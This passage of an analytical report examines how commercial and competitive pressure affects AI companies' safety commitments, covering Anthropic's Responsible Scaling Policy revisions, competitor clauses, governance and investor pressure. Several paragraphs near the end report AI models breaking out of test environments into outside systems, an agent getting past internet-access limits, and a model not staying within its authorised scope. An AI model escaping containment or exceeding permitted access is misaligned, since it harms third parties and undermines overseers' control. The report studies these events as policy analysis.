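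Meta followed in November 2024, exempting US defence agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use in the licence for its Llama models. It argued that American open models needed to succeed against Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older version of Llama. Meta gives Llama away, so wider adoption and goodwill in Washington explain the change better than lost sales do. The old ban was also unusually weak, because Meta couldn't stop people who had downloaded the model from ignoring it, and American contractors were the users most likely to obey it.

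In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. They also argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018. Of the four decisions, this fits the ethics tax argument best, because Google gave competition as a reason and offered no new evidence that AI weapons were less dangerous. Google received its $200 million award five months later.

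But the competition Hassabis and Manyika described was between countries, and the pledge had not shut Google out of defence. In 2022, while the pledge was in force, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. Commercial pressure is a plausible cause of the change, though these facts don't show how much it contributed.

Anthropic moved in the same direction, giving up most of its limits on military work before refusing to drop the last two.

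### What survived

After retreating from broad bans on military use for about two years, companies still felt obliged to promise the two limits that Anthropic defended. OpenAI claimed the same limits, added a third, and strengthened the surveillance clause when people objected, though it could have said that the law was enough and that suppliers should not add to it. It restated all three limits in its July principles on national security partnerships, and in late November it was still presenting them as binding on its Pentagon work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

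OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. This statement and the court briefs from Microsoft and from AI companies' employees are weaker evidence of a norm, because someone can oppose the penalty without agreeing with the limits.

Respectable AI companies still seem to be expected to say that their models won't conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run weapons without human control. It is much less settled whether the companies may decide what those words mean. OpenAI's weapons clause leaves that largely to the Pentagon's policies, and Google's reported terms give it no veto over lawful decisions. A supplier gives up little by keeping such limits while the customer agrees with them, so their survival doesn't show that companies would keep them under pressure.

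The Pentagon has used competition between suppliers to pressure them. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". OpenAI responded in July by supporting legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Congress passed such limits, a contract for "all lawful purposes" would already include them, and a supplier could no longer win the work by leaving them out.

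## Safety policies that loosen when competitors do not follow

A frontier safety framework mostly concerns models that don't exist yet, so a company can go for years without its promises burdening it much, whereas a customer can test a usage restriction at any time by asking for something it forbids. Competition can weaken a framework if the company rewrites it after seeing how much of a burden the promises will be. The text may also already contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard, or not pause, because of what other developers do.

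A competitor clause allows a company to skip a safeguard if its rivals do, which makes the safeguard depend on the ethics tax. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks with language of this kind, and Anthropic's has changed the most.

### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched each level of danger with the security and safeguards it required. The company classed its models at the time as ASL-2, meaning they didn't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own.

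Anthropic promised to pause training, delay releases or both whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next safety level weren't ready, the company had to stop training. It could resume only after closer analysis showed the warning was a false alarm, or after it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place.

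Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would have kept the models they already had, so a pause would have reduced future sales more than current ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

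Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could not justify a model's risks by arguing that rivals' models were just as dangerous. When it assessed how much risk a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic could substantially loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

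By May 2025 the exception covered ordinary competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still required the company to pause training if its security fell short. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. This is close to the argument the company had rejected in 2023. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

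### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong case that not even the most powerful states could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for such models are more modest and consist mainly of security research, closer monitoring, testing and public reports.

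Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It kept a duty to delay only for "highly capable" models, which it initially defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Even then, the duty depends on the competition:

| Situation | Anthropic's duty under version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
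| Every competitor at or near this level has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and at least one has weak safeguards | No duty to delay |

The last row describes a gap between the two duties, and Anthropic wrote no rule for it. The gap matters because it covers the situation that people worried about competition fear most, a close race with at least one careless competitor. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing, since nobody will overtake it soon. Version 3.0 therefore requires caution only when the ethics tax is low. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader likewise takes fewer precautions as its rivals get closer.

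Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is "significant" and whether the evidence about competitors is "clear" or "strong", and it defines none of these words. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Another clause can lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost or less, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay any model while it does so.

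Version 3.0 added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. An early goal was to develop a method that finds weaknesses in Anthropic's models better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

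Every three to six months the company must also publish a Risk Report on its models' dangers, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. If it believes the risk from the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

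These reports make it harder for Anthropic to take a large risk quietly. But the company can report that a model is dangerous, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply with the policy, so the reports are not a substitute for the old duty to stop. The policy requires an outside expert to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk.

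### Later versions

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, it specified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and described this as a clarification rather than a change. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, says the company would "strongly consider" pausing even when the policy does not require it. The duties in the table above are unchanged, but Anthropic is now required to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with only 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because it thought some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

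A more important change affects which models count as highly capable. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its usual pace this year, but AI tools doubled that pace, so progress looked normal. Under version 3.4, that doubling would not count as the dramatic acceleration that triggers the duties, although a model could still qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to detect AI progress that feeds on itself and speeds up. The change narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic might have to pause, but the company's stated reason does not involve competitors.

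### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and said it would probably need help from the national security community.

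Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Rejecting that option counts in its favour, because a company that only wanted to look strict would have found it attractive.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives the fullest defence of it. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, mainly because the old policy had design flaws. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the corresponding security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models heavily enough to have a similar effect.

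Karnofsky doesn't think the old policy failed. He credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed help from busy people across the company, and the policy gave them a shared goal. But the goals for the next level were so daunting that they no longer created urgency. Staff could either gamble on extreme measures that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive. Karnofsky wants policies that reduce risk the most for each unit of "business pain", since burdensome rules with small benefits provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

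Anthropic wrote in the policy itself that a "collective action problem" drove the change, and Jared Kaplan told *Time* much the same. Karnofsky puts design flaws first, but his case also depends on competition. He considered a multi-year pause unacceptable largely because he didn't expect other companies to pause too.

### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For instance, someone who joined the company because it had promised to pause can't easily undo the years they spent there.

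Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He also accepts that the company is responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed to pausing alone. That impression is understandable, because the 2023 text allowed an exception for other developers' behaviour only if catastrophe was imminent. The 2025 text gave a much clearer warning, but only in a footnote.

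Critics can also point out that a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive. Anthropic gave up the firm promise before it ever needed to use the exception. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 both say that the situation Anthropic fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals press ahead, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky replies that a bad commitment can force a company to do things that don't improve safety, and that fixing one early is better than breaking it under pressure.

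*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements the new policy and how other companies react. Their reaction matters because Anthropic was the first to publish such a framework, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

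Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause, which fits this report's definition of erosion. Its new evidence showed that the risk was hard to measure and the safeguards hard to build, but not that the danger was smaller than it had thought in 2023. This judgement applies only to the policy's wording. To show erosion in practice, a critic would need to identify a model that Anthropic trained or released under version 3.0 and that the old policy would have stopped.

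### Was the Pentagon involved?

Version 3.0 took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, two days before Anthropic publicly refused it. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic loosened one policy under pressure while defending another, or that it gave up its pause commitment to please the government.

There is no good evidence for either. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, which are separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and weakening the duty to pause gave him nothing he had asked for. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the dispute. If Karnofsky's account is accurate, he started arguing for the change around February 2025, months before the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove those limits.

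The capabilities of Anthropic's models better explain the timing. On 10 February the company reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold that carried extra duties under the old policy. Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still below it. The company was therefore rewriting its commitments just as they were about to become more demanding. This is consistent with both Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to fix the policy before reaching the higher levels and the critics' explanation that promises last until keeping them requires a sacrifice.

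The two events may still share a cause. One of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the administration responsible for much of that climate was also threatening the company. A shared cause would be a much weaker connection than a deal or a concession.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework has two danger thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. If another developer releases a model that reaches either threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

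- It judges that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter in several ways than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote. Anthropic could lower its safeguards when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold, and it set no limit on how far they could fall. But it promised to campaign for regulation, which OpenAI's clause doesn't require. Neither company promised to restore its safeguards if the rival improved its own.

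Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. Google said that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless developers adopt them widely, and that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It didn't say how many others, what evidence it would need, or whether it would announce a decision not to adopt them.

The companies could share this logic without having copied each other's retreats. According to Karnofsky, METR, a non-profit that helped develop the idea of these policies, recommended an escape clause in 2023. To use it, a developer would have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language assumed much clearer evidence of danger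 than companies are likely to have.

OpenAI is changing its framework again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework and paused some training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

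The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power they need. A rival that skips the monitoring would need about a sixth less computing power for the same training. OpenAI accepted this substantial disadvantage without waiting for its competitors, which counts against the idea that competition only ever loosens safety rules. But OpenAI could still consider relaxing its monitoring if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without such monitoring and the rewritten framework keeps the 2025 clause.

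### How two clauses can become a ratchet

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have safeguards rated 10 on an invented scale. Each has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if the other's are weaker. Neither company can use its clause at first, because their safeguards are equally strong. Then A misses a security deadline and releases its model anyway, which lowers its rating to 7.

The table shows what can happen next if the clauses set no lower limit, and if each company must stay more careful than its rival, as in OpenAI's clause. Both cases assume that each company relaxes as soon as it can and finds it worthwhile to undercut a rival by one point.

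| Step | No limit: A | No limit: B | Stay above rival: A | Stay above rival: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A misses its deadline | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| B uses its clause | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| A uses its clause, if it can | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| B uses its clause again, if it can | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| A fixes its security problem | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The limit stops the decline quickly because A can't use its clause against a more careful rival. Without it, the companies keep undercutting each other. But the safeguards don't recover in either case. A is now able to return to 10, but neither company's clause requires anyone to do so. One missed deadline has permanently lowered both companies' standards, even though each followed its own policy after that.

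A limit defined by a rival's behaviour can also fall almost to the level of the least careful rival. If a third company releases an equally capable model with safeguards worth 2, both A and B could drop to 3 and still be more careful than that company. A fixed minimum of, say, 6 would apply whatever other companies did. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons is a minimum of this kind, but it covers only one type of danger and Anthropic can rewrite it.

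OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk should prevent large reductions in safeguards, but it may allow a series of small ones. Suppose one reckless company creates a 10 percent risk of disaster, and five others each relax their safeguards in a way that adds 1 percentage point. Each of the five could argue that its own addition is small compared with the existing 10 percent, but together they would raise the risk to about 15 percent. To prevent this, each company would have to count the others' relaxations alongside its own.

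Disclosure helps most at the start. If B wrongly believed that A had weakened its safeguards, B might relax first and give A a reason to follow. Public evidence about A's safeguards would prevent that mistake. Customers, employees and governments would also learn when a company had used its clause, so they could object. But disclosure can't stop the ratchet by itself, because accurate news that A has fallen to 7 lets B use its own clause.

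A duty to reverse is the only one of these measures that restores the safeguards, and it needs careful wording. If B must return to 10 only when A does, and A has no duty to return, both can stay where they are indefinitely. It would be better for every relaxation, including those unrelated to competitors, to expire after perhaps six months unless the company could publicly justify renewing it. A would then have to return to 10 once it had fixed its security problem, and B could no longer cite A's lower safeguards to justify its own.

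Anthropic's duty to match better safeguards could also push safeguards up. If B raised its safeguards to 12 at a cost that A could also afford, A would have to try to follow. But A could keep releasing models while it tried, which makes the duty weaker than it looks.

For Anthropic, all this is hypothetical, since it says the situation it fears hasn't arisen. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, but Google has made no such promise.

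### Would a pause hand the lead to less careful companies?

Defenders of competitor clauses point out that a company can pause only its own work. If the most careful developer stops, customers, investors and researchers can move to its rivals, and the least careful rival sets the pace. The developer that paused also loses access to the most advanced models, which it needs for much of its safety research, and governments have less reason to listen to it. Anthropic argues that this could leave the world less safe.

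Karnofsky adds that a pause might not work as a warning. There may be a long period when a company can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince outsiders that it is dangerous. If the company pauses then, people may conclude that it is raising a false alarm, and take it less seriously when the evidence is stronger. He accepts that pausing to warn people might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want a policy that commits Anthropic to it in advance.

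An example with invented numbers shows how this argument can be right. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI, and only the first such AI affects the risk of disaster. That risk is 5 percent if the careful company gets there first and 20 percent if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 12.5 percent. If the careful company pauses for years, the careless one is certain to get there first, and the risk rises to 20 percent. Suppose a pause might instead persuade everyone to slow down, which would cut the risk to 2 percent. The careful company should then pause only if the chance of persuading everyone is above about 42 percent.

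But the conclusion depends on how much safer the careful company is. If its own risk were 15 percent instead of 5, the chance of persuading everyone would need to be only about 14 percent. Every company can believe it is the careful one, and a company deciding whether to pause is poorly placed to judge how much safer it is than the others.

The effect of pausing alone also depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose the company with the 15 percent risk delays for a few weeks. This cuts its risk to 5 percent and its chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent. The overall risk falls from 17.5 to 14 percent, even though its rival does not slow down.

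The assumption that only the winning lab affects the risk also favours the defence. In Gan's model, any lab could cause a catastrophe, and a single lab's restraint reduced the risk. However, the labs in that model were equally careful, so it made no difference to safety which of them won.

The defence therefore justifies dropping a promise to stop for years much better than it justifies dropping a promise to delay a particular model until it passes its tests. The requirements that worried Karnofsky could have meant stopping for years. Version 3.0 doesn't distinguish between a long stop and a short delay, and it requires neither if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor.

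## Investors, employees and accidents as pressure on safety decisions

When no written policy requires a delay, a company's managers decide whether to delay. Investors usually give them reasons to hurry, while employees, customers and the fear of an accident can give them reasons to wait. However, OpenAI's staff once helped defeat a board that was supposed to put the company's mission first.

### The price of safety in Anthropic's prospectus

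The list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus fills 93 pages and includes much of the ethics tax argument. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who don't accept similar limits. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the company also warned that competitive pressure could pull it away from its mission and damage the culture it credits for its success.

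Anthropic's decision not to build some products is better evidence than these warnings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company as saying it had passed up "commercially attractive offerings", such as image and video generation, to save computing power for its research and safety priorities. Only part of that sacrifice counts as an ethics tax, because a company might concentrate on its best research for purely commercial reasons.

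Anthropic reported that safety work took up about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. This is a limited measure of the resources that safety work takes, because it covers a single week and leaves out salaries and delays.

Delays probably cost more. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it would be selling only models at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. Many customers would keep using the newest Claude until a rival offered something better, so how much of the other four-fifths Anthropic kept would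 depend on how slowly its rivals moved.

### Computing contracts and the cost of waiting

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than those payments. Reported totals differ because Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. According to Yeni Şafak, it must pay at least $417 billion regardless of business conditions.

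A company that rented its chips by the week could cut its spending when it slowed down, but Anthropic would have to keep paying. It could still use idle research chips to serve customers. The German finance site finanzen.net reports that Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter and bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. A research pause that summer might even have saved it money by reducing how much extra computing power it had to buy.

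Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. That would cover almost two years of payments at the current rate, but the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 are higher, averaging about $117 billion a year on finanzen.net's figures. The contracts therefore do little to stop Anthropic from delaying a model for six weeks, but they make it much harder for the company to pause for several years.

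Anthropic's investors are also betting on "closing the loop", in which AI systems take over the research that improves them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi. He reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet when the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said its current safeguards would not be enough for models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

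TheZvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company sounds as normal as possible. If he is right, shareholders who expected a normal company will feel misled when it holds back a profitable model, and managers will find it harder to hold one back.

Anthropic could say little in reply because quiet-period rules restrict what a company may say around a listing. It declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) for that reason. But parts of the prospectus count against TheZvi's reading. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". It also warned that its public purpose might make it delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire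 The CEO?* reports. A shareholder who had read these warnings would have little reason to complain about a delay. Anthropic did not say in them how much it would be willing to lose.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status protects directors who choose caution but doesn't require them to be cautious. Under Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone harmed by Claude can't sue on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million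 worth, whichever is less.

Delaware also requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

Voting control at Anthropic matters more than the company's legal purpose. Its seven founders jointly hold a special share that always carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. According to Financial Express, each founder has one vote on how to cast those votes, so any four who agree can outvote all the public shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board.

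| Who | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | 49.9% of votes on general matters | The founders can always outvote them |
| Founders | 50.1% of those votes, which decides three of seven board seats | The Trust fills the other four |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | It can't dismiss the chief executive itself |
| Founders and employees together | Can overrule the Trust, on TheZvi's reading | They have to agree |

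The board can dismiss the chief executive, so the Trust could in principle remove Amodei by choosing directors willing to do it. So far it has used only its power to elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by 7 October the Trust had picked Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat was empty. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have won a three-to-three split against the Trust's directors. There is no public record of the Trust removing a director, or of its directors overruling Amodei on safety.

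It is also unclear how secure the Trust is. In the pre-listing charter, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the Trust, and presumed that any such mechanism was in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Under the new structure, employees have a class of share that carries votes on a few matters. If TheZvi is right that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust together, it restrains the founders only when employees don't support them. Nobody has tested the scenario described in the Los Angeles Times, in which the trustees decide that the founders have lost their devotion to safety and the board's majority tries to correct them.

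The arrangement protects safety decisions from shareholders much better than it protects them from the founders' commercial judgement. The founders hold about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. They have pledged 80 percent of that to charity, which would still leave them about $30 billion. They also sign the computing contracts, which the company will have to pay whatever the shareholders think.

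Investors without a majority can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital and reduces the value of the shares it offers employees as pay. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public purpose. No such discount was visible in November, when the shares sold above the expected price range. Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies also paid the full offer price for $26 billion of non-voting shares. However, several of these buyers are Anthropic's suppliers and may have cared more about keeping its business than about voting rights.

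### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's board was designed to resist investors, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. In November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. Microsoft, the company's main investor, pressed the directors to take him back, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Altman returned after five days, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned.

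OpenAI's board gave way, though nobody had legally overruled it, because the company depended on investors and employees who sided with Altman. The episode isn't a clean test of a safety decision, because the directors hadn't tried to stop a particular model. But a board that wanted to stop one would face the same investors and much the same staff.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried customers and investors that a crisis like OpenAI's couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Her view seems the safer one, since the Trust's directors would also depend on investors and employees to keep the company running.

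Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and replace the directors of a public benefit corporation. The foundation owned about 26 percent of that company after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft did. Delaware's attorney general obtained two further conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can also stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

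This is stricter on paper than Anthropic's arrangement, where directors may weigh safety against returns. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so a foundation decision to overrule the company would have been made by largely the same people. There is no public record of the committee ordering a halt, and OpenAI presented its pauses in 2026 as the company's own decisions.

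### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had breaches to explain after the Hugging Face incident. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

The table lists what the companies stopped. Reinforcement learning, which appears in several rows, trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results.

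| Company and date | What it stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Hugging Face breach and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, ended |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Ended on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Followed the breaches during evaluations | Several weeks |
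| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got past limits on internet access | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended |

The August details come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios. The account of Anthropic's halt comes from the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic described the halt at the end of August but did not give its exact dates. The pretraining delay that Amodei described in November is a separate event.

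Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training in September. Press Trust of India traced the pause to the agent that got online on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both could have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date. In his commentary on Anthropic's October prospectus, TheZvi was already expecting a GPT-6.2 Astra, but he didn't say whether training had restarted.

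The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier, only ten days after Amodei publicly called for slower progress. TheZvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available that autumn. OpenAI was therefore holding back a model while its closest rival sold a better one than any OpenAI had on the market, which is the situation the ethics tax argument describes.

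Nobody outside OpenAI knows what this decision cost. The company could probably afford it. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers. A smaller developer with one good model to sell would have found the same decision much harder.

### Who pays for an accident

Accidents can give AI companies a financial reason to be careful. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, mentions "the need to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". The company may also have to pay for a large loss itself. It told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

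But an accident at one AI company can also hurt its more careful rivals. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic's business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Suppose an accident would cost the industry 100, of which 40 falls on the company responsible and 60 on its competitors. A safeguard costing 5 would reduce the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. On average, it would save the industry 10 but save the company that buys it only 4, so a company that thinks only of profit won't buy it. The numbers are invented, but whenever an accident damages the whole industry's reputation, the company responsible bears only part of the loss, so the risk of accidents puts less pressure on each company than their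 total cost suggests.

An accident may also benefit rivals of the company at fault, if its customers switch to them. That would directly reward caution, but only if customers can tell careful companies from careless ones, which is difficult when both OpenAI and Anthropic have had breaches in the same summer.

### What employees can do

AI companies compete hard for researchers, so a resignation can weaken one company and strengthen a rival. Jan Leike left a senior safety post at OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, he announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had "a lot more to do". It is hard to tell from outside how much this changed the company's decisions.

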